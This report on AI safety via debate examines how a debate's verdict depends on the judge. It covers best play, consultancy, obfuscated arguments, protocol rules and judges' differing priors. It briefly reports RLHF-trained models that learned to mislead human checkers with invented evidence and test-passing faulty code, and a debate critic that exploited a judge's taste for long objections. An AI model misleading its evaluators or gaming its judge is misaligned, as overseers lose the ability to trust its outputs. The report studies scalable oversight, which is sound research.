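# How far the verdict of an AI debate depends on its judge, and which human errors survive the best arguments

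## How a debate between two AI systems produces a verdict

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer or check alone. Two AI systems defend answers to the same question in front of a judge, usually a person and sometimes a weaker AI model, and the judge decides who won. The winner gets the reward, so over many debates the systems learn to say whatever wins. The method is meant to lead the judge to the right answer when both systems argue as well as they can. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that are better than people at a task.

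### Why human feedback stops working

AI assistants learn much of their behaviour from human ratings. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted scores. This requires people to be able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how well people can perform or judge them. People can do some tasks themselves, such as labelling a picture, and a model can imitate them. They cannot do others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to see, in which case the score measures how good the answer looks.

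Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of training on such scores in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used ordinary RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to check the outputs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. The checkers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after the models were trained, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. In one version of the passage task, the checkers accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Without being asked to mislead, the models had picked up habits such as inventing supporting evidence and writing faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tend to run.

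Those models are old and the checkers were in a hurry, but a small recent experiment found a related effect when human approval was not part of the reward. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, trained a model on questions about images and rewarded it only for matching reference answers. The model became more accurate, but ten participants caught only 60% of the false statements they were shown from its image descriptions, compared with 70% for the model before this training. This is probably because training removed more than half of the errors that people spot easily on the test questions, but only a little over a third of those they tend to miss.

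### The game

Irving and colleagues reply to this by giving the judge a helper with the same abilities as the system under scrutiny and the opposite interest. A person who would never find a flaw alone may still recognise it once somebody points it out. The objection may itself be flawed, of course, so the first system gets to answer it, and so on. In its simplest form the game runs like this:

1. Both debaters see a question.
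2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each tries to maximise its probability of winning.

A debate's protocol sets who speaks when, for how long, and what the judge should reward. Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debates are used during training, and afterward the system can state its answer without an opponent or a judge. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect a model that predicts human verdicts to judge most of the training debates. A habit of the human judges can therefore affect far more debates than they ever read.

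"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice then says that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali. If Alice can't think of another statement that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

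The judge felt ready to decide after the second statement and again after the third, but was missing a relevant fact both times. The debate therefore ends when one debater gives up on persuading the judge, rather than when the judge feels confident. This rule is sensible, but it makes the end point depend on what persuades this judge as well as on the facts about Alaska and Bali, since a true and relevant objection doesn't help Alice if the judge would dismiss it.

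Irving and colleagues also consider what should happen if Alice, instead of raising the passport problem, changes her answer to Hawaii, which is warm and requires no passport from an American. Hawaii may well be the best of the three destinations, but Alice should lose because Bali was a sufficient reply to her original answer. This rule gives debaters a reason to open with the best destination, since they expect to lose if they switch. If the judge can rank any two destinations correctly, a debater who opens with anything less loses to an opponent who names a better one.

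The debate also leaves out most of what bears on the question, such as the beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. All the possible points and replies form a huge branching tree, and the judge sees a single path through it. The 2018 paper compares this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can let two copies of the program play the game out and count the score at the end. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to present uses, in which one system submits a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function, the reviewer objects to one step that calls a software library, the first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system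 runs a different version. The judge then has to check only one version number, not the rest of the code. Irving and colleagues (2018) also prove that, for an idealised judge, such narrowing can settle far harder questions than direct checking can.

### The central claim, and what best play means

One path gives the judge evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose their moves well. If Bob overlooks the expedited service, the judge books Alaska for a bad reason. The argument for debate is therefore about best play, in which each debater uses the strategy most likely to win against an equally strong opponent. The case that best play is honest rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They note that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it holds, they hope that training will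 settle into a state where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because an honest debater, who defends the correct answer with true statements, beats any liar.

The claim depends on the judge, although its wording doesn't mention one, because a lie succeeds when the judge believes it and a refutation succeeds when the judge accepts it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) makes this explicit by stating that debaters cannot get away with claims their opponent can refute "in the eyes of the judge". So the claim could be true for one judge and false for another, or true for the same judge on chemistry but false on politics.

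In the original game, neither debater has to lie, and both may defend the same answer. But experimenters usually pick questions with known answers and assign one debater a wrong answer, so that they can count how often the debater with the right answer wins.

Best play is an ideal that training approaches through self-play, in which a model practises against a copy of itself. It is unclear how close training gets to that ideal, or whether it leads to something else. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without the critic, the solver soon learned to get wrong solutions past the judge. With the critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as at the start for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%,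 compared with 72.6% without it. This is encouraging for the central claim. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic's objections kept getting longer, and it won on almost all problems, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured longer objections. A limit of at most 150 words fixed this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. A human judge might not share this model's preference for length, but the players would have the same incentive to find whatever weakness the judge had.

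### Consultancy as a comparison

To measure what the second debater adds, Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison condition called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one assigned answer while the judge asks questions and then decides. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. They designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which an expert tries to be believed and nobody contradicts it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

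In one experiment, people played every part, many of them from New York University's debating team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not, and the debaters could show the judge short verified quotations. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single consultant argued for one answer. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy disappeared, partly because GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers.

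The models have since improved, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a difference between debate and consultancy with Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles. Their judges had no expertise in the topics, which were little-known developments in science and technology, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Despite the gain, accuracy after debate was low, since judges were choosing between two statements and random guessing would have been right about half the time.

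Consultancy is also a rather weak baseline for debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the comparison is unfair when the consultant has to defend an answer it would never have chosen. In their own tests, which used AI judges and problems in code and logic, the consultant defended an answer it had worked out itself. Adding a critic still helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Debate can therefore sometimes beat a fairer form of consultancy, but someone who wants to rely on the verdict mainly needs to know how often it is right.

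### Three ways to a wrong verdict

A debate can reach the wrong verdict because the debaters argue badly, because nobody can find the refutation of a false argument with reasonable effort, or because the judge hears the refutation and still errs. This report is about the third failure, but the other two are easy to confuse with it in experimental results.

Debaters often argue badly. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates between people that ended in the wrong verdict, about two dozen out of 154, and recorded what went wrong in each, often more than one problem. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. Stronger debaters should make this mistake less often, though dishonest debaters will get stronger too.

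The difficulty of refuting a long, false argument is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes how it arose in debates they ran between people on physics questions. The dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater would say the same about a long argument that was sound, so the judge cannot tell the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, an enormous number known not to be prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater could not reliably say which without being able to factorise the number. They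 think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since designed a protocol in which one debater breaks the argument into steps, the other assigns each step a probability, and the first must then say which probability is wrong and in which direction. A debater who does not know where the flaw lies cannot do this reliably, so on average obfuscation no longer helps the dishonest debater, and the honest opponent needs only comparable computing power. However, the protocol also rejects correct arguments whose conclusion depends on very small changes in the probabilities of the steps, so it reduces the problem without removing it.

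In both of these failures, the judge might have decided correctly on hearing the right argument. In other cases the judge hears it and still decides wrongly. In 38% of the wrongly judged debates in Michael and colleagues' sample, the judge failed to take in a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition of the judge's. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. The 2018 paper already raises the problem of judges who believe the false answer before the debate begins. AI judges can fail in a similar way. In the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from debate, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections as one party's testimony instead of checking them. The critics in those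 pairings were also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the judge.

The 38% and the 29% are shares of the mistakes that remained after the arguments people actually gave. A surviving error is a mistake that remains even when the honest debater uses the best argument available. Some of the inattentive judges would presumably have noticed a plainer version of the argument they missed, so their mistakes would not count as surviving errors. Michael and colleagues also warn that their dishonest debaters may have overlooked winning strategies. If so, best play on both sides would produce errors that never appeared in their 154 debates.

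## Whether best play yields one verdict for a given judge

Whether a judge's mistake would survive the best arguments depends on what the judge would decide after hearing them. There may be no single decision, since a judge might keep changing sides for as long as the debaters keep talking, or rule differently on two readings of the same transcript.

### The verdict as a function of question, judge and protocol

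The verdict after best play, V(q, J, P), is the answer that judge J accepts on question q under protocol P when both debaters play their best. It is well defined if exactly one such answer exists. Here the judge is a rule that assigns a winner to every complete transcript and has no goals or strategy of its own. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) recommends treating the judge this way, and models it as a parameter that helps to set the permitted arguments, the stopping point and the debaters' payoffs.

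Suppose that Alice defends "yes" and Bob defends "no". They take turns, Bob speaks last, the number of turns and of possible statements is finite, and the judge always rules the same way on the same transcript. Backward induction, the standard way to solve such a game, starts from the end:

1. Mark every complete transcript with the debater the judge would choose.
2. Go back to Bob's last turn. If at least one of his possible statements leads to a transcript marked for Bob, mark the position for Bob. Otherwise mark it for Alice.
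3. Go back to Alice's turn before that. If at least one of her statements leads to a position marked for Alice, mark the position for Alice. Otherwise mark it for Bob.
4. Continue until the opening position has a mark.

Every position gets exactly one mark, including the opening position, and the debater named there can win whatever the other one says. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result through logic. In a two-turn debate, Alice can force a win if she has a statement to which Bob has no winning reply. Otherwise, Bob has a winning reply to everything she could say, so he can force a win. The same reasoning works for any number of turns.

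The argument requires only that the judge be consistent, so even a judge who awarded every debate to the side that used fewer commas would have a well-defined verdict. Finding that verdict this way is impractical, because with 1,000 possible statements at each of six turns, there are 10^18 transcripts to mark. The winner is unique, but it often has several winning arguments available. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that this leaves a debater free to choose among them for reasons of its own.

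### When the debaters choose their answers

In the original game the debaters also choose which answers to defend, so a unique value for the game doesn't guarantee a unique answer. After hearing the best arguments on both sides, a judge might prefer Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali, and Alaska to Hawaii. If one debater names a destination first, the other can always name one that beats it. If they choose at the same time, neither can do better than picking one of the three at random. Each then wins half the time, which gives the game a unique value even though the judge has no favourite destination.

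Kovařík and Carey found a milder version of this in a model where the answer is a number between 0 and 1. The debaters reveal facts one at a time, the judge updates a belief correctly on each fact, and the debater whose number is closer to the final belief wins more. Speaking last is an advantage, so the final belief is lower when the debater pushing it down speaks last and higher when the other one does. If a coin toss decides the order, every number between those two beliefs is an equally good answer. The range shrinks to a single number when the facts are independent evidence whose weights add up, because the order then makes no difference.

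In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) build uniqueness into their definition of a valid judge. One debater, the Proposer, picks an answer and speaks first, and the other attacks it. A judge is valid only if, for every question, the Proposer can defend exactly one answer against every possible attack. This excludes a judge who believes whoever speaks first, since the Proposer could defend both answers, and a judge who believes whoever speaks last, since the Proposer could defend neither. If Alice argues "yes" and speaks first against Bob, backward induction gives a definite winner under each of these judges, but the verdict flips if Bob speaks first. A verdict can therefore be well defined in the narrow sense and still depend on the speaking order alone.

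### Chance and simultaneous turns

Real people don't always rule the same way on the same transcript. If the judge chooses Alice only with some probability, backward induction still works, but it assigns each position Alice's probability of winning instead of a winner's name. Alice picks the statement that leads to the highest probability, and Bob picks the one that leads to the lowest. If the opening position gets 0.6, Alice has a 60% chance of winning a perfectly played debate, so either debater can win.

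One could treat the answer that wins more than half the time as the verdict. If it wins 60% of the time, a few hundred debates would reveal it, but at 51% it would take thousands. Computer scientists usually exclude such close cases by definition. In the model that Holland and colleagues use, a randomised procedure decides a question only if it outputs "yes" more than two thirds of the time when the answer is yes, and less than one third of the time when it is no. A human judge's rate of "yes" verdicts could fall between those thresholds.

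Simultaneous turns have a similar effect even with a perfectly consistent judge. Irving and colleagues suggest them to remove any advantage of going first or second. Suppose Alice has time for one of two arguments, and Bob has a rebuttal to each but time for only one. The judge chooses Bob if his rebuttal answers Alice's argument, and Alice otherwise. If Alice speaks first, Bob always wins. If they speak at the same moment, each should choose at random, and each wins half the time. A finite zero-sum game always has a unique value, but here the value is one half, which doesn't answer the question being debated.

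### Debates that never settle

When the number of turns is fixed, best play leads a consistent judge to one verdict, but that verdict may depend on the number. For example, if the judge sides with the last speaker and Alice opens, she wins every debate with an odd number of turns and loses every debate with an even number. The verdict keeps alternating as debates get longer, so it has no limit, and it makes no sense to ask what this judge would conclude after hearing everything.

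Such a judge can reason correctly. Kovařík and Carey describe one who must decide whether an odd number of features in a list have the value 1. The judge knows in advance that 1s are generally rare, but every feature in this list is a 1, and the debaters reveal them one by one. Each new 1 switches the count between odd and even, and each time the judge is confident that no more 1s are coming. So after every turn, the judge is nearly certain of the opposite answer from the turn before. The judge's answer stops changing only when the debaters have revealed the whole list.

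More turns can also change the verdict just once. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 20 of its joints are sound, and the judge starts out giving each joint an even chance of being sound. All 20 are sound. The honest debater has ten turns and can prove one joint sound per turn, while the opponent talks only about the paint, which doesn't affect safety. At the end, the judge puts the chance that the other ten joints are all sound at 1 in 1,024 and reasonably decides that the bridge is unsafe. With 20 turns for each side, the same judge would correctly decide that it is safe.

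The holiday debate ended when one debater saw no way to change the judge's mind and resigned. This rule can replace a turn limit, but it doesn't guarantee that a debate ends. A position is settled for Alice if nothing Bob could say from then on, over any number of turns, would win the judge back. With no limit on turns, there are three possibilities: Alice can force a position settled for her, Bob can force one settled for him, or each can prevent the other from doing so. The judge who follows the last speaker is an example of the third, since a losing debater only has to speak again. The rule also requires more foresight than the holiday example suggests. A debater who looks only one statement ahead may resign too early, because the next two statements together might win over the judge even if the first alone wouldn't.

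Some of this is easy to test for, though a stable verdict may still be wrong. Irving and colleagues propose asking judges for their opinion at several points in a debate, since the method isn't working if every statement still changes their minds at the end. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order. If this shifts the judge's final belief in their model, at least one of the equally good answers is wrong by at least half the size of the shift.

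Irving and colleagues would also let a debater argue that the question is too hard to settle in the time available, and have the judge reward a successful argument. In their example, Alice claims that a certain board game will last too long to resolve in 100 moves. The debaters then play it, with Alice trying to delay and Bob trying to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, her claim was false. This adds "unresolved" to the possible verdicts, which seems better than forcing a yes or no from a judge whose answer is still changing. The difficulty is how readily the judge accepts the claim. People would notice if every debate ended in "unresolved", but they might not notice if a debate that should have ended that way got a yes or no instead.

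### What the judge rewards

In a debate with a turn limit, the judge has to decide how to treat claims that nobody has had time to prove. Suppose the judge can add two numbers but no more, and the debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers. In the intended debate, Alice states the total and the sums of the two halves, Bob names the half whose sum he thinks is wrong, and they split that half in the same way. After nine splits they have two numbers left, which the judge can add. How the judge treats the claims along the way determines whether the debaters have any reason to argue like this.

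A trusting judge believes Alice, reasoning that a well-trained debater who speaks first will have picked the right total. The judge then gives little weight to Bob's objections, and Alice loses nothing by refusing to split the sum or by changing to a false total. A distrusting judge believes only what they can check, which in this debate is one sum of two numbers. Everything else they have heard is unproved, so they are still almost as uncertain about the total as they were at the start.

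The judge could instead follow a rule familiar from school debating: accept a statement if nobody answers it and reject it if somebody does, unless the answer is itself rejected. This favours the last speaker, who can object to anything knowing that nobody can reply. The judge could also rule against the first debater caught in a falsehood, but the opponent can't catch a debater who states a total and declines to explain it.

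A more promising rule ties the judge's trust to the number of turns left. If a claim goes unchallenged with five turns to go, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it for five turns. With no turns left, the judge relies only on what they can see. When the debaters disagree about one half of the sum, the rest of the debate is about that half, and its outcome decides the whole. A false total now loses, because Bob can follow the error down to two numbers. It is less clear how much a judge should trust a claim about economics or law that someone could defend for five turns.

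Each of these rules, if stated precisely, gives a finite debate a definite winner. Choosing between the rules requires some other standard, such as whether the winner had the right sum.

### Three arguments and two judges

A small example shows how two consistent judges can end up with opposite verdicts. The question is whether a new drug shortens an illness. The debater for "yes" speaks first and has time for one of two arguments: a trial in which patients recovered two days sooner, or a laboratory study in which the drug slowed the virus. The debater for "no" can then point out that the drug's maker paid for the trial, or say nothing. Ana and Ben would rule as follows:

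| What the judge hears | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, no reply | Yes | Yes |
| Trial, then funding | No | Yes |
| Laboratory study, no reply | No | No |
| Laboratory study, then funding | No | No |

With Ana as judge, "no" wins. If the first debater cites the trial, the second mentions the funding, and if the first cites the laboratory study, Ana isn't convinced. With Ben as judge, "yes" wins, because the trial persuades him and the funding doesn't change his mind. Best play therefore yields one verdict for each judge, but the two verdicts are opposite.

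Ana and Ben disagree on only one of the four transcripts, but best play leads to that transcript when Ana is the judge. If the second debater had forgotten about the funding, both judges would have said yes, and an observer might have concluded that they would always agree. Agreement between judges in ordinary debates is therefore weak evidence that they would agree after the best ones. The table doesn't show who is right. That depends on whether the maker's money affected the trial.

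### Which judge the PSPACE theorem is about

The best-known theoretical result in favour of debate concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, "we can choose a polynomial time judge" (one whose working time is limited in the same way) so that best play in a debate of reasonable length solves it. Many of these problems seem far beyond what such a judge could solve alone.

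Their example is counting the prime numbers in an enormous range, such as up to 2^1000. Alice states how many there are in the whole range and in its lower half, which also fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob picks such a half to divide next. After 1,000 halvings a single number remains. The judge has to do only some addition and subtraction and check whether that number is prime, and Alice's best strategy is to give the true count at the start.

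Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that the judge can do even less of the work. One debater writes out the judge's entire calculation, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of bits the judge must read grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and they estimate it at around 20 for an input of a million bits.

In both results, someone picks the judge to suit the problem, and for every problem there is a judge under whom best play solves it. But debate under a judge fixed in advance, such as a particular doctor or a panel of volunteers, may not solve any problem of interest. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, the judge's rule completely determines which problem the debate solves. If the judge in the prime example accepted any count ending in zero, best play would still have a definite result, but that result would be unrelated to primes.

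Irving and colleagues take the theorem to mean that, above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by the ability of the AI systems. They leave open whether people are above that threshold. Their reading is reasonable for problems like counting primes, because a person who can follow simple instructions without mistakes can act as any suitable judge if somebody writes the instructions down. Nobody knows what instructions to write for a question such as which of two immigration policies is better, so judges weigh the arguments in their own way, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

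Best play also assumes debaters who know how the judge will react. Lechner and colleagues studied debaters who have to learn this as they play. In their smallest example, the judge accepts the right answer if the Proposer gives one particular argument, and otherwise repeats whatever the opponent says. An opponent that considers only its worst case has no reason to object, since it would lose to a perfect Proposer whatever it did. But if the opponent always agrees, a Proposer that happens to start with the wrong answer and the wrong argument will keep giving both. With such an opponent, at least a quarter of all answers are wrong on average. If the opponent always contradicts the Proposer, the expected total of wrong answers is at most one and a half, however many rounds they play.

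Lechner and colleagues also studied judges who sometimes rule wrongly. In the hardest cases they construct, debaters who make at most d mistakes while learning from a reliable judge make at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge rules wrongly k times. So even where a judge's usual reactions define one correct verdict, occasional wrong rulings can keep the debaters from learning to reach it.

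### Computing best play in a small debate

If a debate is small enough, a computer can work out best play and compare the verdict with the truth. Irving and colleagues approximated this in 2018 with handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that was given only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, choosing each move by simulating 10,000 continuations. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. This figure depended on the protocol. It fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, and in that version the honest player won 81.5% of debates when moving second but 67.4% when moving first.

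A follow-up experiment in 2026 computed best play exactly. It divided each picture into 36 cells and let the judge, again a small network trained on random selections, see four of them. One player named a digit, and the two took turns revealing cells, one to raise the judge's confidence in that digit and the other to lower it. There are only 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, so a computer could solve the game for each of 10,000 pictures by backward induction. The digit that did best under perfect play was correct for 95.3% of the pictures. In consultancy, where a single player chose all four cells, the figure was 90.4%.

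Averaging the judge's opinion over all possible selections of cells, with no debate, gave 93.5%, so this result is less impressive than it looks. Across six sets of images, debate was 5 to 23 percentage points better than consultancy, but between 4 points worse and 2 points better than averaging. The second player seems to have helped mainly by keeping the first from finding the rare selections that fool the judge.

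Debate got 4.7% of the digits wrong even though neither player made a mistake, so these errors survived best play. For 99.2% of the pictures, some selection of four cells would have led the judge to the right digit. In most of the failures, therefore, the picture contained enough evidence, but no strategy could show it to the judge while an opponent chose half of the cells.

A judge that has seen only random cells is at a disadvantage when players choose cells on purpose. Judges were therefore also trained on the debates themselves, with the players searching a sample of 1,296 possible plays instead of all of them. When these judges could see which digit the first player had named, they found the right digit 94.4% of the time in consultancy, 93% to 94% in two-turn debates, and only 88% to 89% in four-turn debates. The reason for the drop in four-turn debates is unclear. The judges had mostly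 learned to accept the first player's answer, but they penalised lies often enough to keep that player fairly honest.

A game can have a value and still produce a useless debate, as happened in one variant. Each player named a digit and scored by how much more the judge believed in that digit than in the other player's. When both named the same digit, as they often did, the score was a tie whichever cells they revealed, so any cells counted as best play. The first player's digit was still right about 94% of the time, but a judge who saw only the cells was right in 58% of cases, about as often as with random cells.

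Pictures of digits are an easy test, because even random cells are usually evidence for the correct digit. Random sentences from a long legal file probably wouldn't usually support the right answer, so debate might help the judge more there, or the judge might be easier to mislead.

### From best play to truth

The case for trusting a debate's verdict can be set out as an argument with three premises:

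1. For the given question, judge and protocol, best play leads to exactly one verdict.
2. Competent judges share that verdict.
3. The verdict they share is correct.

Backward induction establishes the first premise for a consistent judge and a finite debate with alternating turns and assigned answers. Outside those conditions, someone has to check that the verdict doesn't depend on chance, the speaking order or the number of turns. As Ana and Ben show, none of this supports the second premise, which requires evidence about how different people, including those who start from different beliefs, respond to the same strong arguments.

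The third premise is the hardest to support from within the theory of debate, because the theory usually takes human judgment as its starting point. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for instance, models human judgment as an oracle that answers yes or no to each small question. A proof in such a model can show that a debate correctly works out what follows from those answers. If people share a mistaken answer, the debate can reason correctly from it to a mistaken verdict that they all accept. Finding such mistakes requires some independent way to check the truth, such as using questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

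## Judges who start from different beliefs

Two people can read the same debate carefully, reason without a mistake, and still pick different winners, because each combines the arguments with what they already believed. We can use probability theory to work out how large such disagreements can be and when more argument removes them.

### The same evidence and two priors

A judge's prior is the probability they give to an answer before the debate begins. Bayes' rule gives the probability they should hold afterwards (the posterior), and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an answer are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and a probability of 0.01 means odds of 1/99. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the answer is true than if it is false. The rule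 is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a town's drinking water contains an unsafe amount of lead. Alice argues that the water is unsafe, and Bob argues that it is safe. One judge, Maya, knows nothing about the subject and starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is unsafe. Another, Tom, has read that about one town in a hundred has this problem, so he starts at 0.01. Alice's best argument is a positive result from a test that detects 80% of unsafe water supplies and gives a false alarm for 4% of safe ones, so its likelihood ratio is 20. Maya's odds rise from 1 to 20, a probability of about 0.95, so she decides that the water is unsafe. Tom's odds rise from 1/99 to 20/99, a probability of about 0.17, so he wrongly decides that it is safe.

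If Alice has nothing stronger, Tom's mistake is a surviving error, although he did nothing wrong. His prior may be better than Maya's. If one town in a hundred really has unsafe water, only 17% of towns that test positive do, and Tom happens to be judging one of those. Someone who reasoned like Maya about every town that tests positive would be wrong five times out of six.

Kovařík and Carey write the rule with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. When the arguments are independent pieces of evidence and each debater has the same number of turns, each debater does best by presenting their strongest arguments. The judge's final log-odds are then the prior log-odds, plus the strength of one side's best arguments, minus the strength of the other side's. The prior contributes the same amount whatever the arguments are, though strong enough arguments can outweigh it. Maya and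 Tom reach different verdicts whenever the combined likelihood ratio of everything they have heard is between 1 and 99.

This makes ordinary differences in priors look manageable. A second independent test of the same quality would bring Tom's probability to 0.80, and a judge who started at one in a million would need only five such tests to favour the right answer. But no likelihood ratio can raise a prior of exactly zero.

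The debaters can also argue about the prior itself. If Bob tells Maya that only one town in a hundred has unsafe water, and she believes him, her estimate also drops to 0.17, and both judges now agree on the wrong answer. Alice might reply that this town has lead pipes, and that one in three such towns has unsafe water. If both judges start from that figure, they reach about 0.91 after the test. Many priors differ because the judges have different information, and a debate can supply what they lack. It cannot resolve differences that a judge cannot trace to anything the debaters could discuss.

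### Judges who trust different sources

If Maya and Tom give an argument the same likelihood ratio, it moves them in the same direction, however far apart they start. They can move in opposite directions if they disagree about how reliable the source is. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.5 that the water is unsafe, and Alice quotes a series of reports in which a government laboratory found it unsafe. Maya thinks the laboratory's reports are right 90% of the time. Tom suspects the laboratory of misreporting and thinks they are right 40% of the time. Both treat the reports as independent. For Maya, each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. For Tom, the ratio is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, so he treats each report as evidence that the water is safe.

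The table shows the probability each judge gives to the true answer, "unsafe", when the judges differ only in their priors and when they differ only in their trust.

| Tests or reports heard | Maya, prior 0.5 | Tom, prior 0.01 | Maya, trusts the laboratory | Tom, distrusts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2 | above 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
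| 3 | above 0.99 | 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 5 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.12 |

Three good tests nearly remove the disagreement caused by different priors, but the disagreement about the laboratory grows with every report, from 0.50 after the first to 0.88 after the fifth.

The best strategy therefore depends on the judge. With Tom judging, Alice should avoid quoting the laboratory, and Bob should quote it. She would do better to find a source Tom trusts, or to show that the laboratory was right in cases he can check himself. If she convinces him that it is right 90% of the time, every report he has already heard starts to count in her favour. But convincing him uses up turns, and he may distrust her evidence about the laboratory too.

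Judges can also disagree about how much to discount evidence because a debater picked it. Suppose Alice could choose from 20 studies, each of which would support her 80% of the time if she were right and 5% of the time if she were wrong. A supporting study drawn at random has a likelihood ratio of 16. But even if she were wrong, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 supported her, so her finding one has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. A judge who takes the study at face value therefore uses a likelihood ratio about ten times as large as the one used by a judge who accounts for her choice. Bob can reduce this difference by presenting the other studies, if he has time.

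### When judges come to agree

Several theorems describe conditions under which people who reason correctly end up agreeing. The best known is in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976). If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

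For the proof, suppose it is common knowledge that Maya's probability is 0.95. Then it would be 0.95 whatever private information she had, as long as that information fit their common knowledge. The average over these possibilities is therefore also 0.95, and it is the probability that the shared prior gives once someone learns only what is common knowledge. The same reasoning applies to Tom, so his probability must equal the same average, 0.95.

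Maya and Tom began with different priors, so they can share their conclusions and still disagree without either being irrational. However, Tom's 0.01 came from something he had read, which makes it a posterior in Aumann's sense. If they would have agreed before learning anything, Maya should infer from Tom's low number that he knows something she doesn't. It is hard to test whether people share such a starting point.

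Blackwell and Dubins (1962) did not assume a common prior. In their setup, as QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains, two people watch the same endless stream of data, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. The two end up making almost the same predictions about the rest of the stream. But the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, so we can't use it to predict what happens after six turns of a debate.

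Two judges can also agree on predictions without agreeing on the answer, as Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) point out in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. Maya and Tom might both become sure that the laboratory's next report will again be "unsafe", while she attributes this to lead and he attributes it to a dishonest laboratory.

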